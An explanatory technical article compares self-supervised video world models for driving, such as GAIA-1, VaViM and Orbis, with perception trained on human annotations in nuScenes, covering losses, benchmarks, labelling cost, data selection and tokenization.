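# Self-supervised autoregressive video world models for driving, compared with perception trained on annotations

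## Learning to drive from recorded video: the basic ideas

A driving video world model is a neural network that predicts how the view from a car's camera will change. It learns from recorded driving by predicting what follows the first part of a clip, with the rest of the clip serving as the right answer. Conventional perception software for self-driving cars instead learns from annotations, which are descriptions of a scene that people or labelling software add after the recording. Both approaches can use the same footage, but they differ in what counts as a right answer during training. Most of their other differences, including the price of the data and the ways of checking the result, follow from this.

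### One clip, two targets

The public dataset nuScenes consists of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. In one scene, the car might approach a crossing while a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Researchers call the car that carries the cameras the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other vehicles in the picture.

An annotator who works on this clip draws three-dimensional boxes around the van and the pedestrian, labels each with a class name, and does the same in later frames. A detector then learns to produce those boxes from the images. The target is compact and easy for anyone to read. For the pedestrian, it gives the class, height, distance and direction faced. Producing these labels takes a lot of manual work. *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that nuScenes took more than 100,000 manual object annotations,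 and that such labels are often imperfect despite the effort.

The other target needs no human annotation. The training software cuts the clip at some moment, gives the network the frames before the cut, and compares the network's output with the frames after it. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training target comes from the data itself. Any moment can serve as the cut, so a recording can yield many training examples. Bartoccioni and colleagues extracted about 59 million overlapping eight-frame clips from roughly 1,700 hours of driving video.

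Annotated boxes leave out almost everything in the image because somebody decided beforehand that pedestrians matter and clouds don't. A network trained to predict later frames has to predict everything the camera recorded, so a distant pedestrian may contribute less to the training error than the sky. But predicting how a pedestrian's image will grow and shift is hard without some information about distance and motion, so a network that predicts well has presumably learned something about both. Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Orbis* that the approach is attractive because the predictive objective could replace many perception components that engineers now set up by hand. However, the objective doesn't require the network to store what it has learned in an explicit form such as "pedestrian, 12 metres".

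### World models and policies

The term "world model" is older than deep learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, trace it to the cognitive scientists' idea that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions there first. Control engineers later wrote such models down as equations, choosing the variables by hand. In the present sense a world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, often given the ego vehicle's actions. For video one can write it as

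p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

where each o is a camera frame, a is an action such as a steering angle and a speed, and p is a probability distribution over possible next frames.

A policy is the part of a driving system that chooses the ego vehicle's trajectory or controls. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) defines the policy and the world model almost symmetrically. The policy takes past images and actions and returns a distribution over the next action, which in this paper is a turning curvature and an acceleration. The world model takes past images and the car's movements, including the next one, and returns a distribution over the next image. Feeding each model's output into the other produces a simulated drive.

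Older world models also kept an explicit state, a short list of variables that summarized everything relevant so far. Most large video models don't, and Wang and colleagues describe the history of frames itself as the state. This spares the designer the difficult choice of what the state should contain, but memory use and computation grow with the length of the video.

### The likeness to language models, and its limits

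Many of these systems borrow their training recipe from language models. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It is autoregressive: it treats the probability of a whole sequence as a product of such steps, each conditioned on everything before it,

P(q₁, …, qₙ) = P(q₁) · P(q₂ | q₁) · … · P(qₙ | q₁, …, qₙ₋₁).

The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), from the British company Wayve, applied this method to driving, with codes for image patches in place of words.

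To produce a longer prediction, called a rollout, the model takes its own output as input, as if it were recorded video. *Orbis*, for example, generates one new frame, appends it to the context, drops the oldest frame and repeats the process. Text generators work in much the same way, but the differences between them and video models shape most of the engineering in this field.

People have already divided writing into words, but images have no equivalent units. A frame of 512 by 288 pixels holds 442,368 colour values, and a single value means even less than a single letter. Hu and colleagues compare the choice of unit to choosing between characters and whole words in text: small units make long sequences of nearly meaningless items, while large units need an enormous vocabulary. For video, a separate network called a tokenizer has to learn the units first. GAIA-1's tokenizer turns each frame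 into 576 codes.

Another problem is that a video model can score quite well by repeating the last frame, whereas a language model that always repeated the last word would score terribly. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about 70 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second, and most of the picture barely changes. Santana and Hotz (2016) warned of this in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, an early attempt from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, citing work in which networks without proper regularisation learned little more than to copy their input and still got low error scores. Spacing the frames further apart makes copying less effective. At the two frames a second that Bartoccioni and colleagues use, the same car moves about seven metres between frames.

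Finally, a driving scene can continue in many ways. So can text, but a language model can list every possible next token and give each a probability, while the possible next images are too many to list. For driving, *Practical Issues of Action-conditioned Next Image Prediction* (2018) describes the next state after an action as "highly stochastic and noisy". Hu and colleagues illustrate this by sampling repeatedly from one opening clip. In one continuation, a white vehicle reverses to let the ego vehicle through. In another, the ego vehicle slows down and gives way.

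Suppose that in otherwise identical clips each of those outcomes occurs half the time. A network trained to predict a single image with the smallest squared error per pixel does best by averaging the two outcomes, which produces an impossible scene with two half-transparent vans. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.69 every time, while a model that gives one of them 0.99 receives 2.3 on average. The penalty therefore pushes a model towards the right probabilities even though each recording contains only one outcome. Models that work without a list of codes need another way to represent these probabilities. Many now use flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise step by step into a realistic frame, so that different noise leads to different futures.

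### What "without labels" means

A video model can use future frames as training targets without annotation, but labels can still enter training through extra inputs or pretrained components. In the strict sense, label-free training means that no person or trained detector has described the contents of the scene for the model.

A car can record its speed and steering without anyone looking at the video. comma.ai's test car did this in 2016, and also logged its position and gyroscope readings. But only whoever operates the car gets these recordings automatically. OpenDV, the largest source of video for several of these models, consists of YouTube driving videos and has no such log. In *Orbis 2*, Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) therefore train their model in two steps. It first learns from 5,890 hours of video without any actions, and then learns to follow steering from 500 hours for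 which motion sensors give the car's path.

GAIA-1 learns to predict image codes, a task Hu and colleagues describe as unsupervised, but 40% of its training examples also came with text. The text came from narration during the drive or from metadata, and a pretrained language model encoded it. The tokenizer that produces the image codes was also trained to match the features of DINO, a pretrained image model. DINO is self-supervised, so this adds no boxes or class names, but it means that GAIA-1 did not learn which patches belong together from driving video alone. Similarly, Mousakhan and colleagues trained the predictor in *Orbis* on raw front-camera video, without maps or depth measurements, but used DINO's successor to help train its tokenizer.

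VaViM, the video model of Bartoccioni and colleagues, comes closest to being self-supervised in the strict sense. Its video pretraining used only front-camera footage, and they call that stage "completely unsupervised". However, they took the tokenizer ready-made from an earlier project, and someone had noted the length of the YouTube videos' opening and closing sequences so that the team could trim them. That took a few seconds of human work per video, much less than drawing a box around every object. The team used recorded trajectories and simple commands (left, right, straight) only when adding a policy later. They call this later data "annotated", although the car itself logged the trajectories.

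GAIA-2 also learns to predict video, but it depends partly on labels. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) feed it 3D boxes from a detector that they retrained on their own data, along with descriptions of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. The labels used to train that detector therefore affect the world model indirectly. Many of the image-generating models listed in *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) also take boxes or detailed maps as input. A network is called a world model because of what it predicts, whether or not anyone labelled the data.

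### From 2016 to continuous latents

Santana and Hotz compressed each frame into 2,048 numbers and trained a small recurrent network to predict the next frame's numbers from the current ones, plus speed and steering. The road kept its structure for 100 generated frames, about 20 seconds, but if the model started on a curve, it soon straightened the lanes. Two years later, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the idea its best-known form in *World Models*, with one network to compress images, one to predict, and a tiny controller to act. They tested it on video games, where 10,000 practice runs are easy to gather, and their predictor returned a probability distribution because the games were partly random. *DriveGAN* (2021) returned to real roads, with 160 hours of driving. GAIA-1 scaled up to 4,700 hours from London and a predictor with 6.5 billion parameters, and made next-token prediction the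 approach to copy.

Since then much of the field has moved from discrete codes to continuous latents, which represent compressed images with ordinary numbers rather than entries from a fixed list. Wayve switched with GAIA-2, citing smoother motion and more faithful reconstruction. Mousakhan and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by building one tokenizer that could serve both kinds of predictor. The continuous version gave clearly better long rollouts and depended less on design details. This result comes from one research group and one pair of models, and VaViM, from the same year, still used discrete codes. But *GeoSCope* (2026) tested a new way of steering generated video on three base models (Orbis, Orbis 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5), and all three use continuous latents.

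### Three uses

A car does not need video of the next few seconds to drive, so a model that predicts it must be useful for something else. Hu and colleagues list three uses: learning representations, planning, and simulating an environment in which a policy can be trained.

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing game experiment is an example of the first. A simple controller that received only the compressed current image scored 632 on average and wobbled through corners. When it also received the predictor's internal state, it scored 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Adding a layer to the image-only controller raised its score to 788, so part of the gap came from the controller's simplicity. The rest seems to come from the predictor's information about what was coming. Researchers hope to get a similar benefit in real driving by pretraining on unlabelled video, then reusing the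 internal features for tasks where labels are scarce.

A system can choose actions by search, in which it predicts the consequences of several manoeuvres and takes the best. Another approach, used by Bartoccioni and colleagues, attaches a policy directly to the predictor's features. Their added module outputs six positions for the next three seconds, and it learned to do this by copying recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning.

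Companies have gone furthest in using world models for simulation. Goff and colleagues trained a policy inside a learned simulator and then deployed it in a real driver-assistance system. Waymo (2026) generates camera and lidar data for its robotaxi software with a model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, partly to simulate events its fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Wayve offers GAIA-3 for validating driving systems (James, 2025, *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in a world model had fewer collisions than the best baseline, although the comparison was also done in simulation.

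All of this depends on the world model representing its environment accurately, a condition that Hu and colleagues state. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, a policy can learn to rely on that braking. There is no agreed way yet to rule this out, and Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

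## How perception is trained from human annotations

Supervised perception already has widely accepted benchmarks. Once people mark where the cars and pedestrians were in a recording, anyone can run a detector on it and count the detector's mistakes. How people mark recordings also limits what a detector trained on them can learn.

### From a drive to a labelled dataset

Most of the systems in this section are trained and evaluated on the nuScenes dataset. To collect it, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) equipped two Renault Zoe cars identically, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar has a range of up to 70 metres and is accurate to about two centimetres. This helps with labelling, because it's hard to tell from a photograph whether a car is 30 or 35 metres away, but the laser points on its bodywork show the distance.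 To synchronise the cameras with the lidar, they triggered each camera as the lidar swept across the middle of its view.

The nuScenes team selected 15 hours of driving, then picked 1,000 scenes from it by hand, about 5.5 hours in total. They looked for busy junctions, building sites, jaywalkers and rare objects such as ambulances, so a score on nuScenes reflects difficult city streets more than an average commute.

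Annotators labelled keyframes, which are moments sampled twice a second. They assigned each object to one of 23 classes and drew a box around it, defined by three numbers for position, three for size and one for heading. They also noted attributes, such as whether a pedestrian was sitting or standing, and gave each object a track identity that stays the same across keyframes in a scene. They labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so an object that appears only in the camera images has no box. The annotations then went through several rounds of checking.

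The result was 1.4 million boxes on about 40,000 keyframes, or roughly 35 per keyframe. The figure of "more than 100,000" annotations in *VaViM and VaVAM* is far too low for the whole set, and some later papers assign all 1.4 million boxes to ten classes, although the boxes cover all 23.

The ten classes belong to the detection benchmark, which merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. It keeps cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians, traffic cones and barriers. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers count as pedestrians. The benchmark leaves out animals, debris, objects that people push or pull, bicycle racks, ambulances, police vehicles, pushchairs, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices. *LiteFusion* (2025) uses the usual split of 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150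 for final testing.

### Inside a camera detector

A detector has to turn six flat pictures into boxes measured in metres. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang et al., 2022) introduced a method for this that several later systems reuse. A network called the backbone first converts each picture into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that describe what each part of the picture contains.

The next step combines the six views into a single bird's-eye-view grid centred on the ego vehicle. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built their driving system UniAD on this design, with a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide. Above every cell the software places a column of points at preset heights, and it calculates where each point would appear in the pictures. A point at (x′, y′, z′) metres appears at pixel (x, y), where

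z · [x, y, 1]ᵀ = T · [x′, y′, z′, 1]ᵀ.

Here T is the camera's known projection matrix and z is the point's depth in front of the camera. The network collects image features around those pixels, weights them and stores the result in the cell. All the points along one line of sight land on the same pixel, so the geometry can't determine which cell contains the car, and the network has to learn that from the labelled boxes.

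Images from a single moment contain little information about speed. BEVFormer therefore keeps the previous grid, shifts it to account for the ego vehicle's movement, and combines it with the current one. This improves its velocity estimates and helps it detect partly hidden objects.

Finally, the detector uses a fixed set of object queries, learned vectors that each gather information from the grid and produce one candidate object with a box, a velocity and a probability for every class. UniAD starts with 900 queries, as does *SToRe3D* (2026), a detector that carries some of its queries over from earlier frames. A typical keyframe has about 35 labelled objects, so almost all the queries should predict no object.

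### Two predictions and one labelled car

The candidates come out in no particular order, so the training software must decide which one to compare with which label. It uses an algorithm that finds the cheapest overall pairing and allows each label only one prediction. UniAD then calculates the detection loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

L = 2 · L_class + 0.25 · L_box.

The box loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the labelled ones. The class loss is a focal loss, a variant of the logarithmic penalty used for language models. In its common form, leaving out a constant factor, it is −(1 − p)² ln p, where p is the probability the detector gives to the right answer. The factor (1 − p)² makes the penalty very small when the answer is nearly right. Without it, the hundreds of easy "nothing here" answers could contribute far more to the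 loss than the few real objects.

Suppose a scene has one labelled car, which is 4.5 metres long and is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left. Prediction A places it 20.6 metres ahead and 2.8 metres to the left, with a length of 4.3 metres. Prediction B has the right length but places the car 22 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left. Both predictions are otherwise correct. For simplicity, the pairing cost here uses the same formula as the loss.

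| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "car" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum of box differences | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Cost of pairing with the label | 2 × 0.009 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.27 | 2 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.79 |
| Loss once A has the label | 0.27 | 2 × 0.330 = 0.66 |

A is the better match, so it gets the label. B is only about two metres off, but the loss doesn't take that into account. B's correct class is now "background", to which the network gave a probability of 0.4. This error accounts for about 70% of the total loss of 0.93. If training lowers B's car probability to 0.1, B's loss falls to about 0.002. The network thus learns to produce one box per object, so it doesn't need the separate step that many older detectors use to remove duplicates.

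### Scoring the detector

The benchmark scores predictions differently from the training loss. It counts a prediction as correct if its centre is close enough, measured along the ground, to the centre of a labelled object of the same class. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule over the more common measure of how much two boxes overlap because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap.

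Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident predictions usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, ignoring the parts where either is below 10%. Mean average precision then averages over the ten classes, C, and four distance limits, D, of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

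mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) · Σ_c Σ_d AP(c, d).

The mAP score is based partly on a half-metre limit that camera systems often fail to meet, and it counts traffic cones as much as cars, so an mAP of 57% doesn't mean that the detector finds 57% of objects.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes. For predictions within two metres of a label, the benchmark measures five average errors: position in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes. With e standing for each of these errors,

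NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ_e (1 − min(1, e))].

Two detectors from 2019, MonoDIS and PointPillars, had almost the same mAP but different NDS because of the second half of the score. MonoDIS, which used only cameras, had an mAP of 30.4%, and PointPillars, which used only lidar, had 30.5%. MonoDIS had errors of 0.74, 0.26, 0.55, 1.55 and 0.13. Its velocity error, 1.55, is above one and scores zero, so the five terms add up to 2.32 and its NDS is (1.52 + 2.32) / 10, or 38.4%. PointPillars had an NDS of 45.3%. Nearly the whole gap comes from its lower velocity error of 0.32 metres a second, because the differences in the other four errors roughly cancel out.

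Camera detectors have improved a lot since then. BEVFormer reached an NDS of 56.9% in 2022, and *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports an NDS of 64.13% and an mAP of 57.09% on the test set. Systems that combine several kinds of sensor still score much higher. *MambaFusion* (2026), for example, reports an mAP of 74.7%.

### From boxes to a planned path

A driving system also has to work out where the road goes, what other road users will do and which path to take. Engineers have usually built separate modules for these jobs, so an error in one can pass unnoticed into the next. UniAD trains the whole chain in one network, with planning as the final goal. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it "a conceptual turning point". *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), introduced soon afterwards, takes a similar approach but represents the scene more simply, with lines and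 arrows instead of dense grids.

| Stage | UniAD's output | Training target | VAD's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Boxes that keep their identity over time | Labelled boxes, classes and track identities | Boxes and classes, without a tracking stage |
| Mapping | Lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area | Annotated map | Lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, drawn as lines |
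| Motion forecasting | Six possible paths for each road user over six seconds | Later positions of the same labelled objects | Several possible paths for each road user |
| Occupancy | Ground cells that each road user will cover over two seconds | Areas that labelled objects cover in later frames | None |
| Planning | Ego vehicle's path for three seconds | The path the human driver took | The same |

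The planning target needs no annotator because the car records its own path. Motion forecasting also learns from what happened next, as a video world model does, but its targets include only the boxes that annotators drew around objects and the identity they gave each object.

The stages in UniAD pass query vectors to one another, which can carry more information than finished boxes. The ego vehicle has its own query, which exchanges information with the queries of other road users. The planner combines the ego query with a command (left, right or straight on) and uses the bird's-eye-view grid again to produce a path. Hu, Yang and colleagues show a case in which the tracking stage missed a stationary car, but the planner still gave weight to the area where it stood. If the planner had received a conventional list of boxes instead, its input would not have included the car. Finally, an optimization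 step moves the path away from cells that UniAD predicts other road users will occupy.

The team trains UniAD in two phases because they found this more stable. The first phase trains tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, and the second trains all five tasks together for another 20.

VAD uses its explicit scene during training to discourage dangerous plans. If a planned position comes within a set distance δ of another road user's predicted position, VAD adds a penalty equal to the shortfall,

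penalty = δ − d when d < δ, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance between them. The limit is 3 metres along the road and 1.5 metres sideways, since cars often drive side by side but need more room in front. Similar penalties apply when the path comes within a metre of the road boundary or points in a different direction from the lane. These rules need distances in metres and a known lane direction, which VAD has because it learned them from labels.

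Hu, Yang and colleagues removed the intermediate tasks to test whether they help. Adding tracking and mapping to motion forecasting cut the average error of the best forecast path from 0.815 to 0.736 metres. For planning, the full system had a collision rate of 0.43%, against 0.77% for a version trained on planning alone. The planning test was open-loop, meaning it compared plans with a recording, so it can't show what happens when the car follows its own plan. The full system started from the weights of a BEVFormer already trained on labelled boxes to detect objects. If the planning-only version did too, the comparison understates how much the boxes contributed.

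### What labels provide and what they exclude

Because every box has a class and a position, developers can find out where a detector fails. In the 2019 comparison, MonoDIS and PointPillars had similar mAP but differed widely on individual classes. PointPillars, which uses lidar, was much better at finding cars, with an average precision of 68.4% against 47.8% for the camera-based MonoDIS. On bicycles, its average precision was only 1.1% against 24.5% for MonoDIS, because so few laser points land on a thin frame. Caesar and colleagues also separated the results by conditions. The mAP of a MonoDIS variant was 58% lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set, and that of PointPillars was 36% lower. An engineer can use these results to decide what data to collect, such as more night driving. An average error over all the pixels of a predicted video doesn't provide this breakdown.

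However, the class list also determines what the detector learns to ignore. Suppose prediction B in the example had fitted an ambulance perfectly and classified it as a truck with a probability of 0.6. Annotators did draw boxes around ambulances, but the benchmark discards them, so B would have no label to match and would receive the same penalty of 0.66, just as if its box were around empty road. Training doesn't reward a detector for recognizing ambulances, but it may still recognize many of them, because they look like vans and are too rare in the data for this penalty to have much effect.

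Developers sometimes have to work around gaps in the annotations. Annotators didn't label the individual bicycles in a bicycle rack, so Caesar and colleagues removed all the lidar points inside racks before training PointPillars. Otherwise the detector would presumably have learned to treat those bicycles as background. VAD's map has no traffic lights, so Jiang and colleagues had to add a separate network to recognize them when testing the system in the driving simulator CARLA.

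### Cost and automatic labelling

Assume, for illustration, that drawing and checking a box takes ten seconds. The 1.4 million boxes in nuScenes, which cover 5.5 hours of driving, would then take about 3,900 hours, or around two years for one full-time worker. Labelling the 1,700 hours of video used to train VaViM in the same detail would take about 300 times as long. Tracking software and interpolation can reduce this work. In early tests, Caesar and colleagues found that boxes drawn twice a second were good enough to fill in the frames between them automatically.

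Much labelling now uses models to produce the boxes themselves. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods, including applying pretrained models, combining evidence from different sensors, and training on a model's own predictions as if they were labels. All of these scale much better than manual labelling, but they introduce noise, and the labels can drift over time or fail to line up with the objects. Automatic labels may also have the same blind spots as the model that made them. For example, a model with no class for pushchairs won't label pushchairs in the new data.

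The nuScenes team automated the blurring of faces and number plates because they considered it too expensive to mark them by hand in 1.4 million images. They ran detectors set to miss as little as possible, discarded any detection that didn't overlap a known pedestrian or vehicle, and blurred the rest. This worked without new labels partly because people had already drawn boxes around the pedestrians and vehicles.

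*MVAT* (2025) is part of research that tries to train 3D detectors with less manual 3D labelling. In this approach, one model generates 3D boxes and an ordinary detector learns from them. The evaluation uses a version of NDS without velocity and attributes, because work in this area focuses on the static properties of boxes. It therefore doesn't show whether automatic labels can replace manual ones for moving traffic, where a planner needs velocities most.

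Another way to save money is to label fewer scenes and choose them better. Xu and colleagues recommend manual work for rare or safety-critical scenes and automatic labels for common ones. They suggest ranking a scene s by

V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s) + w_d · D(s),

where R is the physical risk, U is the current model's uncertainty, D is how much the scene differs from the existing training data, and the weights w set their relative importance. The ranking changes as the model improves, because scenes that used to be difficult lose their value. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar idea to VAD-Tiny, the small version of VAD. The method starts with a random sample spread across different kinds of scene and trains the system on it. It then runs the system over the unlabelled clips to choose which ones to annotate next, until the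 budget runs out.

### Detectors rarely start from nothing

Supervised detectors usually start with a backbone already trained on other images, sometimes with different labels and sometimes with none. *FreqPDE* (2025) uses a backbone pretrained on nuImages, a companion collection of labelled driving images. *SToRe3D* starts from EVA-02, a family of image models whose basic training is to reconstruct the features of hidden image patches, which requires no boxes. The benefit of pretraining varies. In tests by Caesar and colleagues, PointPillars reached 27.6% mAP when trained from random weights and 28.9% with a backbone pretrained to classify photographs. PointPillars is a lidar detector, though, and a camera backbone probably has more to gain from photographs.

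World models can also rely on perception trained on annotations. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes systems such as UniAD and VAD for needing expensive 3D annotations. Its planner learns to predict future features of the scene without such labels, but it gets geometric information from VGGT, a pretrained 3D vision model, and object categories from Grounded-SAM, another pretrained model. A final phase of reinforcement learning reduces the planner's reward whenever the ego vehicle's box hits that of another road user, so this phase again needs boxes around the surrounding traffic.

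## Choosing driving video and turning frames into tokens

Video world models can train on hundreds or thousands of hours of driving because nobody has to annotate the frames. Developers still have to choose which video to use, then compress it heavily because processing every colour value in every frame would take too much computation. A model can't learn about anything the video doesn't show or the compression removes.

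### Where the hours come from

Hu and colleagues trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving video at 25 frames a second, about 420 million images. Wayve recorded the video in London between 2019 and 2023, so all the streets, buses and road markings come from one city. Wayve's cars also logged their own motion.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected the OpenDV dataset from YouTube for *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*. They chose 43 uploaders with long, good-quality driving videos, which gave them 2,139 videos and 1,747 hours. Using a language model to read the video titles, they estimated that the dataset covers at least 40 countries and 244 cities. It includes forest roads and heavy snow, which ordinary datasets seldom contain.

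The YouTube cameras are uncalibrated, so their focal length and mounting height are unknown. A detector like BEVFormer couldn't use this footage directly, because it needs the projection matrix to connect pixels with positions in metres. A video predictor doesn't need the matrix, and training on footage from many cameras may help it work with a new one. But without calibration it has less information about distance, since a car 40 pixels wide could be close to a wide-angle lens or far from a telephoto one.

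Web video also needs cleaning. Yang, Gao and colleagues cut off the beginning and end of each video, had a captioning model describe every frame, and searched the captions for words such as "watermark" and "blurry" to find frames to remove. When Bartoccioni and colleagues prepared the same videos for VaViM, they also dropped everything that wasn't exactly Full HD, so that shrinking the frames wouldn't distort shapes. This removed only 2.5% of the total duration.

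For *Orbis 2*, Mittal and colleagues combined driving video from four sources. The largest is NATIX, a crowd-sourced collection from the United States, Europe and Japan, which supplied 2,374 hours. The others are an NVIDIA dataset (1,633 hours), OpenDV (1,124 hours) and BDD100K, a public set of American dashcam clips (659 hours). They give the total as 5,890 hours, although the four figures add up to 5,790. Only part of the NATIX video is public, so other groups can't repeat the training exactly.

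A small collection of video can be enough. For the first *Orbis*, Mousakhan and colleagues had 2,747 hours available and used about 280. They removed OpenDV's night drives with a brightness filter, and its uneventful drives by searching the video titles for certain words. The model produced better long predictions than several competitors trained on far more video. However, it trained almost entirely on daylight video, so those results are weak evidence of how it would do at night.

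### Rebalancing the clips and holding back roads

Most recorded driving is ordinary. If training used every GAIA-1 clip equally often, the model would mostly see common weather, common routes and steady speeds. Hu and colleagues therefore changed how often each kind of clip appears. If a fraction f of the clips has some property, such as rain, each of those clips gets a sampling weight of

w = 1 / f^α.

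With α = 0 the mix of clips stays the same, and with α = 1 every category appears equally often. The team used 0.5. Each category's share after weighting is proportional to f · w, which equals √f when α = 0.5, so a mix of 90% dry and 10% rainy clips becomes 75% dry and 25% rainy.

The training software gets this mix by discarding clips at random. In the example, it could keep all the rainy clips and a third of the dry ones, which together make up 40% of the recording. Keeping equal amounts of each would leave 20%. Hu and colleagues describe 0.5 as a compromise between balance and the amount of data discarded.

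They balanced the tokenizer's data by latitude, longitude and weather. For the predictor they added categories of steering and speed, because a predictor has to learn the difference between a car that is about to brake and one that isn't, and a single image looks much the same in both cases. This method only works for recorded properties. The car's log records position, speed and steering, but not which clips show a wheelchair user or a ladder in the road. The nuScenes team picked unusual scenes by hand, and a team that wants more of them for self-supervised training needs some similar way to search.

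Test data also needs to be chosen carefully. Wayve's cars drove some streets many times, so a model could do well on a new recording partly because it had memorized the buildings. Hu and colleagues set aside 400 hours for validation, including drives through areas they had marked on a map. By keeping only the frames from inside those areas, they could test the model on roads that were not in its training data and compare the result with its performance on familiar roads. OpenDV has no precise positions, so Yang, Gao and colleagues held back all the videos from three uploaders. This prevents the same video from appearing in both the training and test sets, but other uploaders may have driven the same roads.

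### How many frames a second

GAIA-1's driving video was recorded at 25 frames a second, but its predictor uses every fourth frame, or 6.25 a second. Each training sequence has 26 frames and lasts about four seconds. With the text and action inputs, it contains 15,860 tokens. At the full frame rate, four seconds would take about 63,000 tokens. Because the predictor compares tokens with one another, the number of comparisons would grow about sixteenfold. A separate video decoder later fills in the missing frames.

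| Model | Training video | Frames a second | Length of a training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | 4,700 hours, London | 6.25 | 26 frames, about 4 seconds |
| VaViM | About 1,700 hours, YouTube | 2 | 8 frames, about 4 seconds |
| Orbis | About 280 hours, OpenDV and BDD100K | 5 | 6 frames, about 1 second |
| Orbis 2 | 5,890 hours, four sources | 2 and 10 | 6 frames, 3 seconds; 10 frames, 1 second |

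A low frame rate covers more time with the same number of tokens, and it makes copying the last frame a poor way to predict the next one. But it can hide fast events. A car's indicator flashes roughly once or twice a second. If it flashes exactly twice a second, a model given two frames a second gets every frame at the same point in the flash, so the light appears to be always on or always off. Orbis 2 uses two rates. One predictor runs at two frames a second and forecasts roughly how the scene will change, and the other fills in the detail at ten frames a second.

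### From a patch to a code

GAIA-1 and VaViM both use vector quantization, which replaces each small region of an image with an entry from a fixed list. An encoder network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, with one vector for every 16 by 16 pixels. The software then compares each vector z with all the entries c₁, …, c_K in the codebook and keeps the number of the nearest one:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖².

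Suppose a codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) for an image patch. The squared distances to the entries are 0.05, 1.45 and 5.05, so the token is 1, the index of the nearest entry. A decoder network then rebuilds the image from the codebook entries, so it receives (1, 0) for this patch instead of the original (0.9, 0.2).

The encoder, the codebook and the decoder learn together, but the nearest-entry step causes a problem. Changing 0.9 to 0.91 doesn't change the token, so the decoder's errors give the encoder no hint about which way to adjust. The usual remedy is called the straight-through estimator, which Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Driving Tokens*, write as

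z̃ = z + sg(c − z).

Here c is the chosen entry, and sg means that the training software treats the bracketed expression as a constant. The value of z̃ is c, but its slope with respect to z is 1. The encoder therefore receives the correction computed for (1, 0) and applies it to (0.9, 0.2).

This shortcut works only if the two vectors are close. A commitment loss, proportional to ‖z − sg(c)‖², pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen entry. In the example, this loss is 0.05 before weighting. The entries also have to move. GAIA-1 uses a second loss that pulls each entry towards the vectors assigned to it, while Yao and colleagues set each entry to a running average of those vectors. Some entries may never be the nearest to any encoder output, so Yao and colleagues reset unused entries during training.

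The remaining losses compare the rebuilt image with the original. A reconstruction loss adds up the pixel errors. On its own, it favors blurry images, because if the code records that there are leaves but not exactly where, a smooth green patch has a smaller error than sharp leaves in the wrong places. A perceptual loss therefore compares the two images through the features of a pretrained network, which respond to edges and textures. An adversarial loss adds another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and penalizes the tokenizer when the discriminator succeeds. These two losses make the pictures sharper but not necessarily more accurate. For example, the rebuilt image can show a road sign with convincing letters that differ from the original ones.

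GAIA-1's tokenizer minimizes

L = 0.2 L₁ + 2 L₂ + 0.1 L_perceptual + L_adversarial + L_codebook + 0.1 L_DINO,

where L₁ and L₂ are the absolute and squared pixel errors, L_codebook covers the two losses that keep vectors and entries together, and L_DINO compares the codes with DINO's features. The weights don't show how important each term is, because the terms have different scales.

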